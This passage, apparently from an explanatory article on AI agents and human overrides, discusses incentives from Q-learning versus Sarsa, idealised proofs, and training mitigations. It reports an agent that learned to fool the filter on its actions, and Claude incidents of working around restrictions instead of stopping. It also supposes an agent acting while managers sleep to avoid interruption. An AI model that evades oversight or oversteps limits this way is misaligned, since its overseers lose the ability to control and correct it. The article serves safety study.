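| Sarsa, using the action that took place | Yes | No |
| Search for whatever earns most reward overall | Yes | Yes |

The table shows which incentives each method creates, but an agent may lack the skill or opportunity to act on them. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent did act on such an incentive, learning to produce inputs that fooled the program filtering its actions.

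Ignoring overrides can lower an agent's reward. The Q-learning robot earns an average of 6 in the hall when it could have earned 7 in the corridor. Langlois and Everitt note that such an agent will also fail to notice and avoid damage to itself. It plans as if its own choice will always go ahead, and in a long task that assumption makes later steps fail after an edit. An agent therefore needs to take an override fully into account in its current plan, without learning to choose future plans that people are less likely to override.

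These proofs concern idealised learners with unlimited practice, and developers train language-model agents by other methods. Language-model agents have still behaved similarly. According to the passage quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are cases in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

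Developers who train agents on records of past work can reduce the risk by marking which actions a person forced, so that they can avoid penalizing the agent when a job earned less because someone stepped in. The agent may still learn what the person wanted, such as a shop that stays open in the evening, and this helps it propose better plans. If it instead learns when managers tend to interrupt, it could start the move while they are asleep.
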